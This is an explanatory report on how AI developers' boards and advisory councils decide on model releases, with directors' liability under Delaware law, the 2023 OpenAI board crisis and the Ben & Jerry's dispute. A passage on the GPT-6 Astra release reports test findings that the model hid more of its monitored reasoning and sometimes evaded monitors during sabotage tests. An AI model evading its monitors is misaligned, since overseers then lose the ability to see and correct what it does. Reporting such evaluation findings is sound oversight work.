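# Fiduciary boards and stakeholder advisory councils at AI developers

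## What boards decide and what advisory councils do

Corporate governance is the set of rules that determines who controls a company and whom they answer to. The central body in an American corporation is the board of directors, or fiduciary board. It holds legal authority over the company and owes it legal duties of care and loyalty, called fiduciary duties. Many companies also have an advisory council, which gives advice but has no vote and normally owes no fiduciary duties.

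OpenAI and Anthropic both shielded their boards from shareholders, on the theory that directors under less pressure to make money would make safer decisions. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, describes both designs, neither of which reserves a vote for users or the wider public.

### One release and the people with a say in it

In September 2026 OpenAI had to decide whether to release GPT-6 Astra. It was the first model the company had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, the higher of the two capability levels in its safety rules. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a person directing each step. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections. It judged them sufficient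 on 1 September and released the model two days later, with tighter limits on access to the most advanced cyber functions.

The evidence on the day was mixed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra kept within its authorised scope better than its predecessor, but revealed less in the written reasoning that OpenAI monitors. It also reported that the model could sometimes evade the monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. Later that month OpenAI delayed the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that this version "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the model had become more persistent in its tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour.

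OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) describes how the company decides whether to release a model. A Safety Advisory Group of the company's own safety leaders reads one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate. "OpenAI Leadership" receives the recommendation and makes the decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees major releases and can delay one until the model meets safety criteria, as the Dutch technology site Tweakers reported in *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*.

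Other people may only comment. The Safety Advisory Group may ask independent experts for an opinion but need not. Employees can raise concerns and request a summary of the test results. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, its written justification for accepting a risk draws on external experts "as available and appropriate". Neither users nor the operators of systems that Astra might attack have a vote at any of these steps. OpenAI's two posts on Astra attribute the judgement to "we" and name no officer, committee or director, so an outsider cannot tell at which level anyone hesitated.

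The law is clearer about who can be held liable for the decision. If a stockholder believed that the release breached a duty to the company, the natural defendants would be the directors and senior officers. An outside expert who had commented on the evidence would normally face little risk from such a suit. If someone used Astra to help break into a hospital's network, the hospital could not bring this kind of suit, because the directors owe it no fiduciary duty, and it would have to sue on other grounds.

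### The board's authority and duties

Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, as McDonnell and Rozenshtein note in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (2024), so Delaware law usually applies. Section 141(a), in the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, puts a corporation's business and affairs under its board's direction unless the charter provides otherwise. Stockholders provide capital and bear the financial risk but do not run the business. Their main power is to elect directors and, in most cases, to remove them by majority vote without giving a reason.

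The board may delegate its powers to a committee, but only directors can sit on it. An outside safety researcher can therefore speak to the committee and answer its questions, but cannot vote unless they become a director.

Directors owe two basic duties, loyalty and care. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company and not for themselves. It also forbids them to break the law for profit, and it is the basis for lawsuits over failed oversight. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. *The Delaware Way*, an official State of Delaware guide, explains that courts consider how much time directors had, what they read, how critically they read it and whether they took expert advice.

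The law expects more of directors than courts enforce. Delaware judges call the expectation the standard of conduct and the court's test the standard of review. For most decisions, the test is the business judgment rule, a presumption in the directors' favour. A court will not second-guess a decision, even one that later looks foolish, if most of the directors have no conflicting interest and they act in good faith and with due care. Lack of care here means gross negligence, which Vice Chancellor Cook (2026) likened to recklessness in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* Many charters include an exculpation clause, which frees directors from paying damages for carelessness, but never for disloyalty or bad faith.

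For Astra, this means a board that had read the test reports and questioned the safety staff would be in an equally strong position whether it then allowed the release or blocked it. This would hold even if the board allowed the release and the model went on to do great damage.

### Reliance on advisers

Directors of an AI company cannot personally check whether a model evades its monitors, but Section 141(e) fully protects them when they rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, employees or board committees. It also protects good-faith reliance on reports from anyone else, if the director reasonably believes the matter is within that person's professional or expert competence and the company chose that person with reasonable care.

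The wording covers some advisers more readily than others. It easily covers a panel of virologists that reports on biological risk. It covers a panel of users, teachers or trade unionists only on matters within its members' professional or expert competence, and their objection to a product may not rest on that competence. A director who wants legal cover therefore has a stronger reason to consult experts than to consult the people affected.

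Section 141(e) protects directors who rely on advice but does not require them to follow it. Directors may overrule their advisers, and *The Delaware Way* warns them against accepting information blindly. A written warning still has some force, because the duty of care requires directors to consider all material information reasonably available to them. Once a warning is in the board's papers, directors who never discussed it will find it harder to show that they took care.

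### Three legal forms

The duties of care and loyalty apply in every form of corporation. The difference lies in what the directors must be loyal to.

The goal of an ordinary corporation is its long-term value for stockholders, and directors may consider employees, customers or the public only as a means to that goal. This still leaves room for safety, because a disastrous release would also hurt stockholders, and the business judgment rule protects directors who justify a decision on those grounds. McDonnell and Rozenshtein accept that safety-minded managers have significant leeway, but think legal and non-legal norms still push managers towards profit.

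Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with a wider duty. Section 365(a), in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, requires a PBC's directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of those whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter. Under section 365(b), the directors owe no duty to the people affected. Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and only if they together hold at least 2 per cent of the shares. For a company worth $150 billion, the value that McDonnell and Rozenshtein give for OpenAI's 2024 funding round, that is $3 billion of stock. Once a PBC lists on a stock exchange, $2 million of stock is enough. The directors must report to stockholders on the public benefit at least every two years, but the public sees the report only if the company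 chooses to publish it or its charter or bylaws require it.

Directors also have a safe harbour, under which they satisfy their duty if their decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares does not by itself create a conflict of interest. Unless the charter provides otherwise, if a director without a conflict fails to balance interests as required, that failure does not count as disloyalty or bad faith, so an exculpation clause will cover it.

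The Delaware Court of Chancery applied the safe harbour in July 2026, in a case unrelated to AI. MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, needed cash quickly. Two of its lenders, who already owned about a quarter of the stock, offered $20 million on terms that would raise their holding to nearly 85 per cent. The board gave the decision to three directors with no interest in the deal. Investors with more than half of the shares asked in writing for a stockholder vote, but the three directors approved the deal without one. Holders of nearly 30 per cent of the shares then sued.

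Cook dismissed the suit. The plaintiffs conceded that the three directors were disinterested and that they had no facts to show gross negligence. In their complaint, they challenged the search for a better price, which concerns only one of the three interests in section 365(a). When they argued that nothing in the record showed any balancing, Cook replied that they could have demanded the company's books and records before suing but had not. He held that PBC directors need not pursue the best price alone when control of the company changes hands, but he left open whether courts should examine such deals more closely than the business judgment rule allows.

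This ruling can reassure an AI company's board whether it delays a model at its investors' expense or releases a doubtful model after reviewing the file on it. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told Time in 2024 that the public benefit corporation form gives a board "a flexibility, not a mandate", and that he knew of no way for the public to sue to enforce the mission.

A nonprofit has no stockholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains that its directors owe their duties to the charity's purposes, so they may give up revenue for the mission without having to justify it as good business. This leaves them free to put safety first. But usually only a fellow director or the state attorney general can sue them, and the board typically chooses its own successors. McDonnell and Rozenshtein regard this as a potentially severe accountability problem. A board could misunderstand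 its mission for years before anyone with standing to sue objects.

### What an advisory council is

Delaware's rules on management deal with directors, officers and committees of directors. An advisory council is none of these, and a company can create one by resolution, by contract or simply by announcing it. Council members have no vote and normally owe the company no fiduciary duty, although a contract may bind them to secrecy. They also have no general right to information, so they see what management decides to show them.

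Within those limits, councils differ a great deal. A council's charter may include a safety mandate, which is a written list of the safety questions the company must bring to it. The council may also have a budget to hire its own testers and the right to publish its advice to an audience the company does not control. A council without these powers learns about a release when the public does, while one with all three can put pressure on a careless board.

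### Authority, liability and representation

Discussions of AI governance often confuse three properties that a body can have separately. Authority is the power to make decisions that bind the company. Liability is exposure to lawsuits for making those decisions badly. Representation is about whom the members speak for, and the best evidence is usually who chooses them and who can remove them.

| Body | Authority | Liability | Representation |
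|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary board | Full | To the company and its stockholders | Stockholders |
| Mission-bound board (PBC or nonprofit) | Full | PBC: suits over the balance only by holders of enough stock. Nonprofit: suits usually only by directors or the attorney general | PBC: stockholders, unless the charter gives seats to others. Nonprofit: often nobody outside the board |
| Board with employee seats | Full; employee directors vote with the rest | The same for every director | Employees for some seats, stockholders for the others |
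| Council with binding powers | Only over the matters assigned to it | Depends on how it got its powers | Whoever chooses its members |
| Purely advisory council | None | Normally none to the company | Affected groups, a profession or nobody |

A director elected by employees may speak for them in the boardroom but owes the same duties as every other director, so cannot simply vote as the staff would like. The board of a public benefit corporation must weigh the public's interests, but the public does not elect the board and cannot sue it.

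A council with binding powers is the hardest kind to classify. If the charter transfers some of the board's powers to other people, they also take on the corresponding duties under section 141(a). A contract can also create a veto. MPower, for example, needs its lenders' written consent to take on debt, merge, or hire or fire managers. A company might in principle promise a safety council a similar veto over releases, and the council's liability would then depend largely on the terms of the promise.

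### Stakeholder voice and safety expertise

Whether a board becomes more careful by listening to more people depends on who those people are. McDonnell and Rozenshtein list several groups that could choose directors: employees, as in worker cooperatives; customers, as in credit unions; suppliers, as in farming cooperatives; AI safety organisations; and the government, to which they would give one or a few seats but no majority. Customers may care most about price, privacy and a product that does not change often. Employees may care about their jobs, and neither group necessarily has a view on whether a model could help somebody build a weapon.

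Some stakeholders may even prefer more risk. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* uses the word "superstakeholders" for staff and suppliers with a large stake in future profits, such as the OpenAI employees who threatened to leave when the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023. It argues that staff paid only a salary would want a stable employer, whereas those with shares have the same appetite for risk as investors. An employee seat could therefore make a board more or less cautious, depending on how the company pays its staff.

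Safety experts are well placed to judge whether Astra's safeguards would stop a capable attacker, but their expertise gives them no special right to decide for other people whether the benefit to those who defend computer networks justifies the remaining risk to everyone else. This limitation applies to the first members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects directors. Anthropic's executives chose them for their knowledge of AI safety, national security and social enterprise, and no outside constituency voted for them.

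AI developers usually give the board both authority and liability, and keep stakeholder voice, where it exists, outside the board. It is unclear whether this separation protects safety or weakens it. The argument for it is that someone identifiable has to decide and answer for the decision, that directors can take expert advice without handing over the decision, and that council members can speak bluntly because they risk no lawsuit. One argument against it is that the liability is weak, since directors who read the reports and have no conflict of interest will seldom lose in court. Those who can sue are mostly investors, who may well profit from a hasty release, while the people a release might harm have neither a vote nor a claim for breach of duty.

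## What directors can be held liable for when safety fails

A careless director will rarely pay anything, but one who never looked for danger, or saw it and did nothing, can lose the protection that Delaware law gives to honest mistakes. Stockholders can then bring an oversight claim, also called a Caremark claim after the 1996 case that established it. These claims are the main way a safety failure makes a director personally liable in Delaware, and some have ended in very large settlements. They are therefore a good test of whether liability makes boards attend to safety.

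### How the oversight duty developed

Caremark International, a healthcare company, paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements after federal investigators accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. Its stockholders sued the directors for failing to stop the payments. Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement that cost the directors nothing, but his opinion set out a new duty for directors to try in good faith to make sure that a system exists to keep them informed about what the company is doing. They are liable only for a sustained or systematic failure of oversight.

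The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a suit against the directors of AmSouth, a bank whose staff had failed to report suspicious transactions. In a passage quoted in a later opinion, *Davidson v. Ikard*, the court said directors can be liable if they "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls", or if they had a system but consciously failed to monitor it, and so kept themselves from learning of problems that needed their attention. AmSouth's directors won because the bank had a reporting system, although it had not worked.

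The court in Stone also treated a failure of oversight as a breach of loyalty, not of care. That helps plaintiffs, because an exculpation clause never covers disloyalty, but it also makes their task harder, because they must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty. Charles Elson, a retired law professor, said in Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026) that until Marchand v. Barnhill, nobody had expected a board to be caught by such a demanding standard. Elson now sits on the board of the company in that case.

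Blue Bell Creameries made ice cream and little else. In 2015 its products gave customers listeria, and three died. According to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*, Blue Bell recalled everything it sold, stopped production at all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workforce. Jack Marchand, a stockholder, demanded the company's records. VanHofwegen writes in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a summary of the case, that management had received ten reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak. Marchand said none of these reports appeared in the minutes of that year's board meetings.

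Blue Bell's board had no committee for food safety, no regular time set aside to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report bad news to the board. The company replied that it complied with food regulations and that government inspectors visited its plants. Strine (2019), in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, held for a unanimous Delaware Supreme Court that this showed what managers did, not what the board did. Food safety was "mission critical" to a company whose business was ice cream. The court inferred from the silence in the minutes that the directors had made no good-faith effort to oversee it. The court was ruling only on the complaint, at a stage when judges assume that the alleged facts are true.

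Blue Bell settled a separate suit over the outbreak for $60 million in 2020, but Marchand's case continued after his death and in February 2026 became the first oversight claim to reach trial. Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing* (2026) reported that a company vice president testified that Blue Bell had found possible listeria in 2011, and that the then chief executive had stopped further testing and put the ice cream on sale. When the trial ended in late March, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) still described a win for the directors as highly probable, although their testimony about how warnings reached them had surprised the court.

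Boeing's directors faced a similar suit after two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let stockholders proceed on both grounds from Stone. According to The D&O Diary (2021), a blog on directors' liability insurance, she found they had adequately alleged that the board had no means of overseeing aircraft safety before the first crash and ignored warnings between the first and the second. No committee had responsibility for safety, and directors heard about it mainly when managers chose to raise it. Weil (2021) noted that where the documents Boeing handed over contained nothing in the directors' favour on a point, Zurn inferred that no such evidence existed.

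Boeing's directors settled before any trial on the facts, for $237.5 million according to JD Supra. Insurers paid the money to Boeing because the directors had owed their duty to the company. The passengers' families had to bring their own claims.

### Why most claims fail

In August 2026 Zurn, by then a justice of the Delaware Supreme Court, dismissed a second oversight suit against Boeing's directors. The suit followed an accident in January 2024, when a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a 737 at about 15,000 feet over Portland, Oregon. *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (Larkin, Bookout and Bannon, 2026) explains that the plug's bolts were missing. Workers had removed them to make a repair, had not put them back and had not recorded the removal.

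The stockholders' complaint spent ninety-five pages on the board's own reports, which contained dozens of warnings about suppliers, inexperienced workers and weak quality control. Zurn treated these reports as evidence for the directors because they showed that the board was monitoring the company. Some of the warnings had nothing to do with door plugs, and the directors had agreed to slow production for the sake of quality. Boeing had also set up an Aerospace Safety Committee. Mondaq's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference To Directors In Risk Management Cases* quotes Zurn's conclusion that the law does not hold directors liable "merely because a generalized risk materialized".

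Boeing's two cases differ mainly in what the board could prove it had been told. This matters because liability requires bad faith, meaning a conscious dereliction of duty. A warning therefore counts only if the need to act on it is so clear that ignoring it implies the directors deliberately disregarded their duty. A director who reads a worrying report, questions the staff and decides that their plan is good enough has not acted in bad faith, even if the plan fails.

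Courts also give directors discretion over how much business risk to accept, but not over whether to obey a clear legal obligation. In 2009, for example, the Court of Chancery dismissed oversight claims against Citigroup's directors over the bank's large losses on subprime mortgages, treating the losses as the result of business risk rather than lawbreaking. This distinction matters for AI because few laws yet specify how safe a model must be. A board that releases a model with a known weakness can usually present its choice as a judgement about risk.

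Some claims do lead to payouts. Bloomberg Law's examples include a suit against the directors of Cencora over suspiciously large opioid shipments, which settled for $111 million, and one over Meta's Cambridge Analytica data scandal, which settled for $190 million. The court ultimately dismissed a suit over sexual harassment at McDonald's because the board had tried to deal with the problem. Plaintiffs do best when they can show that directors knew about unlawful conduct and did nothing.

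### Whose money is at risk

Exculpation removes claims for damages over carelessness. Indemnity, a company's promise to reimburse its directors, covers much of the cost of defending against other claims. Under section 145 of the Delaware Code, a company may pay a director's legal costs if the director acted in good faith. It may not pay the damages or settlement in a suit brought on the company's behalf, because it would be paying itself.

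The same section lets a company insure directors against losses that it could not reimburse. Typical policies exclude deliberate wrongdoing, but often only once a court has finally established it, which gives directors a strong reason to settle before judgment. Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026) notes that insurers have paid to settle such claims at many other companies, and suggests that Blue Bell's directors fought on partly because their cover was limited. Directors can therefore lose little beyond time and some embarrassment, even when a settlement is very large.

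Senior officers have somewhat less protection than directors. Since 2022 a Delaware company has been able to exculpate them too, but not against claims brought on the company's own behalf. In 2023 the court in the McDonald's litigation allowed an oversight claim against the head of human resources to proceed (covered at the time by the CLS Blue Sky Blog). An AI company's chief executive who hid a test report from the directors could be more exposed to liability than the directors themselves.

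### Who can sue

An oversight claim belongs to the company, so a stockholder has to bring it on the company's behalf, in a derivative suit. Open Casebook's *Shareholder Litigation* describes fiduciary duties as "toothless" without such suits, and says courts encourage them by awarding generous fees to the lawyers who win. The stockholder must first ask the board to sue, or show that asking would be futile because too many directors face a substantial likelihood of liability themselves. Plaintiffs have to show futility before they can question any witnesses, so they rely on company records that stockholders have a right to demand. Delaware has curtailed that right, a change Bloomberg Law calls a direct response to the growing number of oversight claims.

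A PBC's stockholders can also sue over how the board balanced its duties, but section 367 requires them to hold at least 2 per cent of the shares if the company is unlisted. The section covers only these suits, so the holder of a single share should still be able to bring an oversight claim.

Even a large stockholder has to overcome the safe harbour in section 365. People the company affects may sue it under ordinary injury law, but they cannot enforce its public benefit purpose.

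### A risky release, with and without a broken law

Suppose a private PBC worth $500 billion has built a model that can find flaws in hospital networks. Its directors spend a day reviewing the test reports. The safety staff estimate a one-in-twenty chance that criminals will get around the safeguards within a year, and half of them advise waiting. No law forbids the release, and no director stands to gain from it personally. The board approves the release. Six months later, a gang uses the model to shut down forty hospitals, and patients die.

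The hospitals and the patients' families can sue the company for negligence, and they may win if it failed to take reasonable care. They have no claim against the directors for breach of fiduciary duty. To hold a director personally liable, they would generally have to show that the director took part in the wrongful conduct, and a vote to approve a lawful product is weak evidence of that.

A stockholder could try an oversight claim to recover what the company lost in compensation and cancelled contracts. The first ground fails because the board had a reporting system and used it. The staff's advice to wait might count as a red flag under the second ground, but the directors discussed it and accepted the risk, which is different from consciously ignoring it. If the release earned more than the attack cost, the company may have no loss to recover. Stockholders who together hold $10 billion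 of shares could challenge the balance the board struck, but the safe harbour would very probably defeat their claim.

Suppose the company also broke California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. The act's main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state, and make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only the attorney general can seek a penalty, of up to $1 million per violation. The act creates no liability for directors and gives the hospitals no claim.

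It can nevertheless change the stockholder's claim. Suppose the company's framework promised that outside testers would attack the safeguards before any release at this level. The directors' papers showed that nobody had done so, but they approved the release anyway to beat a competitor. They would have knowingly caused the company to break the law, which counts as disloyalty even if it looked profitable. The business judgment rule and the exculpation clause would no longer protect them. The stockholder could seek to recover the penalty and any larger losses that followed from the violation, but would have to prove that outside testing would probably have prevented those larger losses.

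The result would be different if staff had skipped the test without telling the board. A court would then ask whether the directors had any system for checking that the company followed its framework. It might well consider following the framework as central to an AI developer as food safety was to Blue Bell, but directors with a working system would probably win, as AmSouth's did.

Letting the company write its own framework weakens the arrangement. It would be very hard to show that a board knowingly broke a promise as loosely worded as OpenAI's on the use of external experts. A company may also revise its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. A board that wants to skip a test could therefore remove the requirement first, so that skipping the test is again a business decision rather than a legal violation. Because SB 53 exposes directors most when their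 company has made specific promises, the company's lawyers have a reason to keep those promises vague.

### The first suits over AI

*How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reported in May that no Delaware court had ruled on an oversight claim about AI risk.

Stockholders have begun to sue directors of companies that develop AI. In April 2026, a stockholder sued Adobe's chief executive and 13 other current and former officers and directors in a federal court in California. The suit followed several others in which copyright holders accused Adobe of using their work, and it alleges that the share price fell by more than 25 per cent (The D&O Diary, 2026). A later suit accuses Microsoft's directors of knowingly allowing copyright infringement in the development of its AI products.

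Both suits concern copyright, not dangerous models. Copyright is a natural place to start because the company may have broken a law and an injured party is already in court. Someone who wanted to sue over a reckless release would have no broken law or injured party to cite until a statute applied or the harm occurred.

The Microsoft suit has also drawn insurers' attention. The D&O Diary connects it to "silent AI", the industry's term for AI losses that fall under policies written without AI in mind. If insurers respond by excluding such claims, directors will risk more of their own money. Insurers that continue to cover them might ask to see a board's safety procedures before renewing its policy.

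### When an adviser becomes liable

Stockholders have little legal recourse against an advisory council member who gives honest but mistaken advice. The member may still be liable for breaking a contract, for example by leaking test results, and a paid expert can be liable for professional negligence. An adviser can also be liable for knowingly helping directors breach their duties.

In the best-known Delaware example, RBC Capital Markets v. Jervis (2015), the state Supreme Court upheld damages of about $76 million against RBC, a bank that had advised the board of the ambulance company Rural/Metro on its sale. RBC had misled the board about the company's value and hidden its own efforts to earn fees by lending to the buyer. An exculpation clause does not cover outside advisers, so RBC was liable for its part in a breach of the duty of care even though the directors could not have been made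 to pay damages for it. A testing firm that concealed a model's failures in order to keep its contract would run a similar risk, but a council member who unsuccessfully warned against a release would not.

Advisers face more risk when their influence turns into control. Delaware judges mostly use the term "de facto director" for someone who sits on a board after a flawed election. For outsiders, they have looked at who actually made the decision. In a 2018 case about the software company Basho, the Court of Chancery held a venture capital investor liable after it used its veto rights to cut the company off from other funding and force it to accept the investor's own terms. The court objected to how the investor had used the vetoes to run the company, not to the vetoes themselves. Under British statute, a person becomes a "shadow director" if the directors are accustomed to act on that person's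 instructions, although giving professional advice does not count.

On either approach, a council is safe from liability if the board considers its advice and decides for itself, even if the board nearly always agrees. The risk grows if the council starts to instruct staff directly or if directors approve its decisions without reading them. A company that wants outsiders to have real power over releases may therefore have to offer them indemnity and insurance, as it does its directors, which costs more than keeping the council advisory in both name and practice.

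### Discipline or paperwork

Boeing offers some evidence that liability disciplines boards. After the crashes, the company expanded its reporting to the board, created its safety committee and tightened its manufacturing controls, and the board later agreed to slow production. But Larkin and colleagues attribute the reforms to agreements with the Justice Department and the Federal Aviation Administration, settlements with stockholders, and the company's own initiatives, so nobody can say how much the threat to directors contributed. A regulator probably has more influence than stockholders because it can ground aircraft, while insurers will pay for settlements with stockholders.

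Lawyers' advice to boards supports a less flattering view. After the 2021 decision, the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) reminded directors to oversee safety, and added that documenting their oversight was perhaps even more important for litigation. Zeberkiewicz and Greco (2020) drew a similar lesson from Marchand. The door plug case shows that good board papers do not guarantee good safety practice. Boeing's directors received copious reports on manufacturing risks while its workers removed bolts from an aircraft without recording it.

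Zurn had a sensible reason for not holding those reports against the directors. If each warning in a board's papers could become evidence of disloyalty, directors would ask for fewer warnings. The rule protects the flow of information but provides little scrutiny of what directors do with it. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, want the law to require a board-level safety committee at AI start-ups. Such a committee would make it harder for a board to remain ignorant, but its minutes would also give directors a strong defence.

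Even a successful suit protects investors first, because it compensates the company for its own losses, and other people's injuries matter only as a cost to the company. Directors may also overestimate their duty to make money. As *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* recounts, the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argue in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017) that boards choose profit partly because they believe the law requires it. If so, a vague fear of lawsuits could push a board towards a hasty release as easily as away from one.

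The case for liability is strongest where a statute sets a clear safety rule and the board must know whether the company obeys it, and much weaker where directors must decide how much danger people outside the company should bear. Companies can also look for states whose law is more lenient towards directors. Texas presumes by statute that directors act in good faith, and stockholders there must prove fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of the law. One defence lawyer told Bloomberg Law that a shareholder-friendly judgment against Blue Bell's directors could make Delaware lose its advantage over Texas and Nevada.

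## When a board defends the mission against investors and staff

Investors and employees can defeat a board's decision, even one that would stand up in court, by threatening to withdraw the money and labour the company needs. Two boards designed to resist investors have met such opposition. OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive in November 2023 but agreed within five days to reinstate him. The independent directors of the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's fought its owner in public for more than four years and have since lost their seats.

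### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it moved its staff and business into a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. The nonprofit's directors kept full control of the subsidiary, and only they could elect or remove directors of the nonprofit. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, conclude that these directors were apparently obligated only to the nonprofit's mission. That mission was to build safe artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) for the benefit of all humanity. Microsoft owned 49 per cent of the subsidiary and had committed up to $13 billion, but it elected no directors. Investors received a written warning that they could lose everything and should think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

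Three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The others were Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive; and Tasha McCauley, a management scientist at the RAND Corporation. At noon on 17 November 2023, Sutskever and the three outsiders told Altman on a video call that they were removing him as chief executive and director. Brockman, who was not on the call, resigned in protest. The board announced that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

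Microsoft heard the news moments before the public did. It promised publicly to work with the new leadership but privately pressed for Altman's return, as did the venture capital firm Thrive Capital and other investors. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die. One director answered that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". This was a defensible statement of a nonprofit director's duty, but it gave the staff and investors no reason to accept the decision.

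On 19 November the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of Twitch, and told employees that dismissing Altman was "the only path to advance and defend the mission". Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at the company. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that Microsoft also assured every OpenAI employee of a job. The next day 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

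The board gave in on 22 November. Altman returned as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined. Microsoft gained the right to send a non-voting observer, which it later gave up. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

No court had ruled against the directors, and they kept every legal power they had held on 17 November, but they were about to lose all their staff. They also depended on Microsoft for computing power. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off the company's access to its servers.

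### What the 2026 trial added

Some of the people involved later testified in a lawsuit filed in 2024 by Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk accused Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying the nonprofit mission. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026.

Toner testified that Altman's dismissal began when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns about him. Robertson and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial live, reported that she described a "pattern of behavior", including problems with "honesty and candor", rather than one decisive act. She had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter, which she said did not surprise her because she was used to the board knowing little. Sutskever said he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year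 before the board acted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported Murati's complaint that Altman told one person one thing and another person the opposite.

Altman disputed this. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he testified, according to California Insider. When Musk's lawyer said that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all testified that he had lied to or misled them, Altman replied that he did not agree, The Mendocino Voice reported. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Musk had sued over OpenAI's turn towards profit, so the verdict does not settle who was right about the board's dismissal of Altman.

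The directors' motives remain in dispute. Press reports from 2023 emphasised fears that Altman was commercialising AI too quickly, and a quarrel over a research paper in which Toner criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. In her testimony, Toner puts more weight on Altman's honesty. The two explanations overlap, because directors cannot judge whether a release is safe if they do not hear about it. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the directors may simply have disliked Altman.

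The testimony makes it harder to dismiss the board as a few outsiders with a theory about distant dangers, because two of the company's most senior executives shared its complaint about Altman's candour. Yet both signed the letter demanding his return, which suggests that many employees may have signed because they feared the company would collapse, whatever they thought of him.

Musk's lawyer also questioned Altman about his conditions for coming back, which the lawyer said included removing the old board and vetting a new one with the approval of Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. Altman says he returned at the board's invitation because he cared about the mission and the people. If the lawyer's description is accurate, Microsoft, an investor with no right to elect directors, had a say in choosing them.

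### Ben & Jerry's and its owners

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded their ice cream company in Vermont in 1978 and ran it for both profit and social good. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half their peak value, and in 2000 the consumer goods group Unilever bought it. To close the deal, Unilever agreed to a board it could not control, on which it filled two of the eleven seats. Independent directors held the other nine, chose their own successors, and could be removed only at the request of a majority of them.

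Vermont law lets the owners of a closely held company set its board's powers by agreement. Under the sale contracts, Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations. The board was primarily responsible for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, and it allocated the charitable budget. It could also stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in a way that most directors reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand. It could not hire or dismiss staff, or control the company's spending beyond its donations.

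The board and Unilever kept their disputes private for twenty years. By the board's account, it won at least one of them, over the chief executive's 2008 proposal to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. Unilever kept the factory open after the directors objected that closing it would devastate the local economy.

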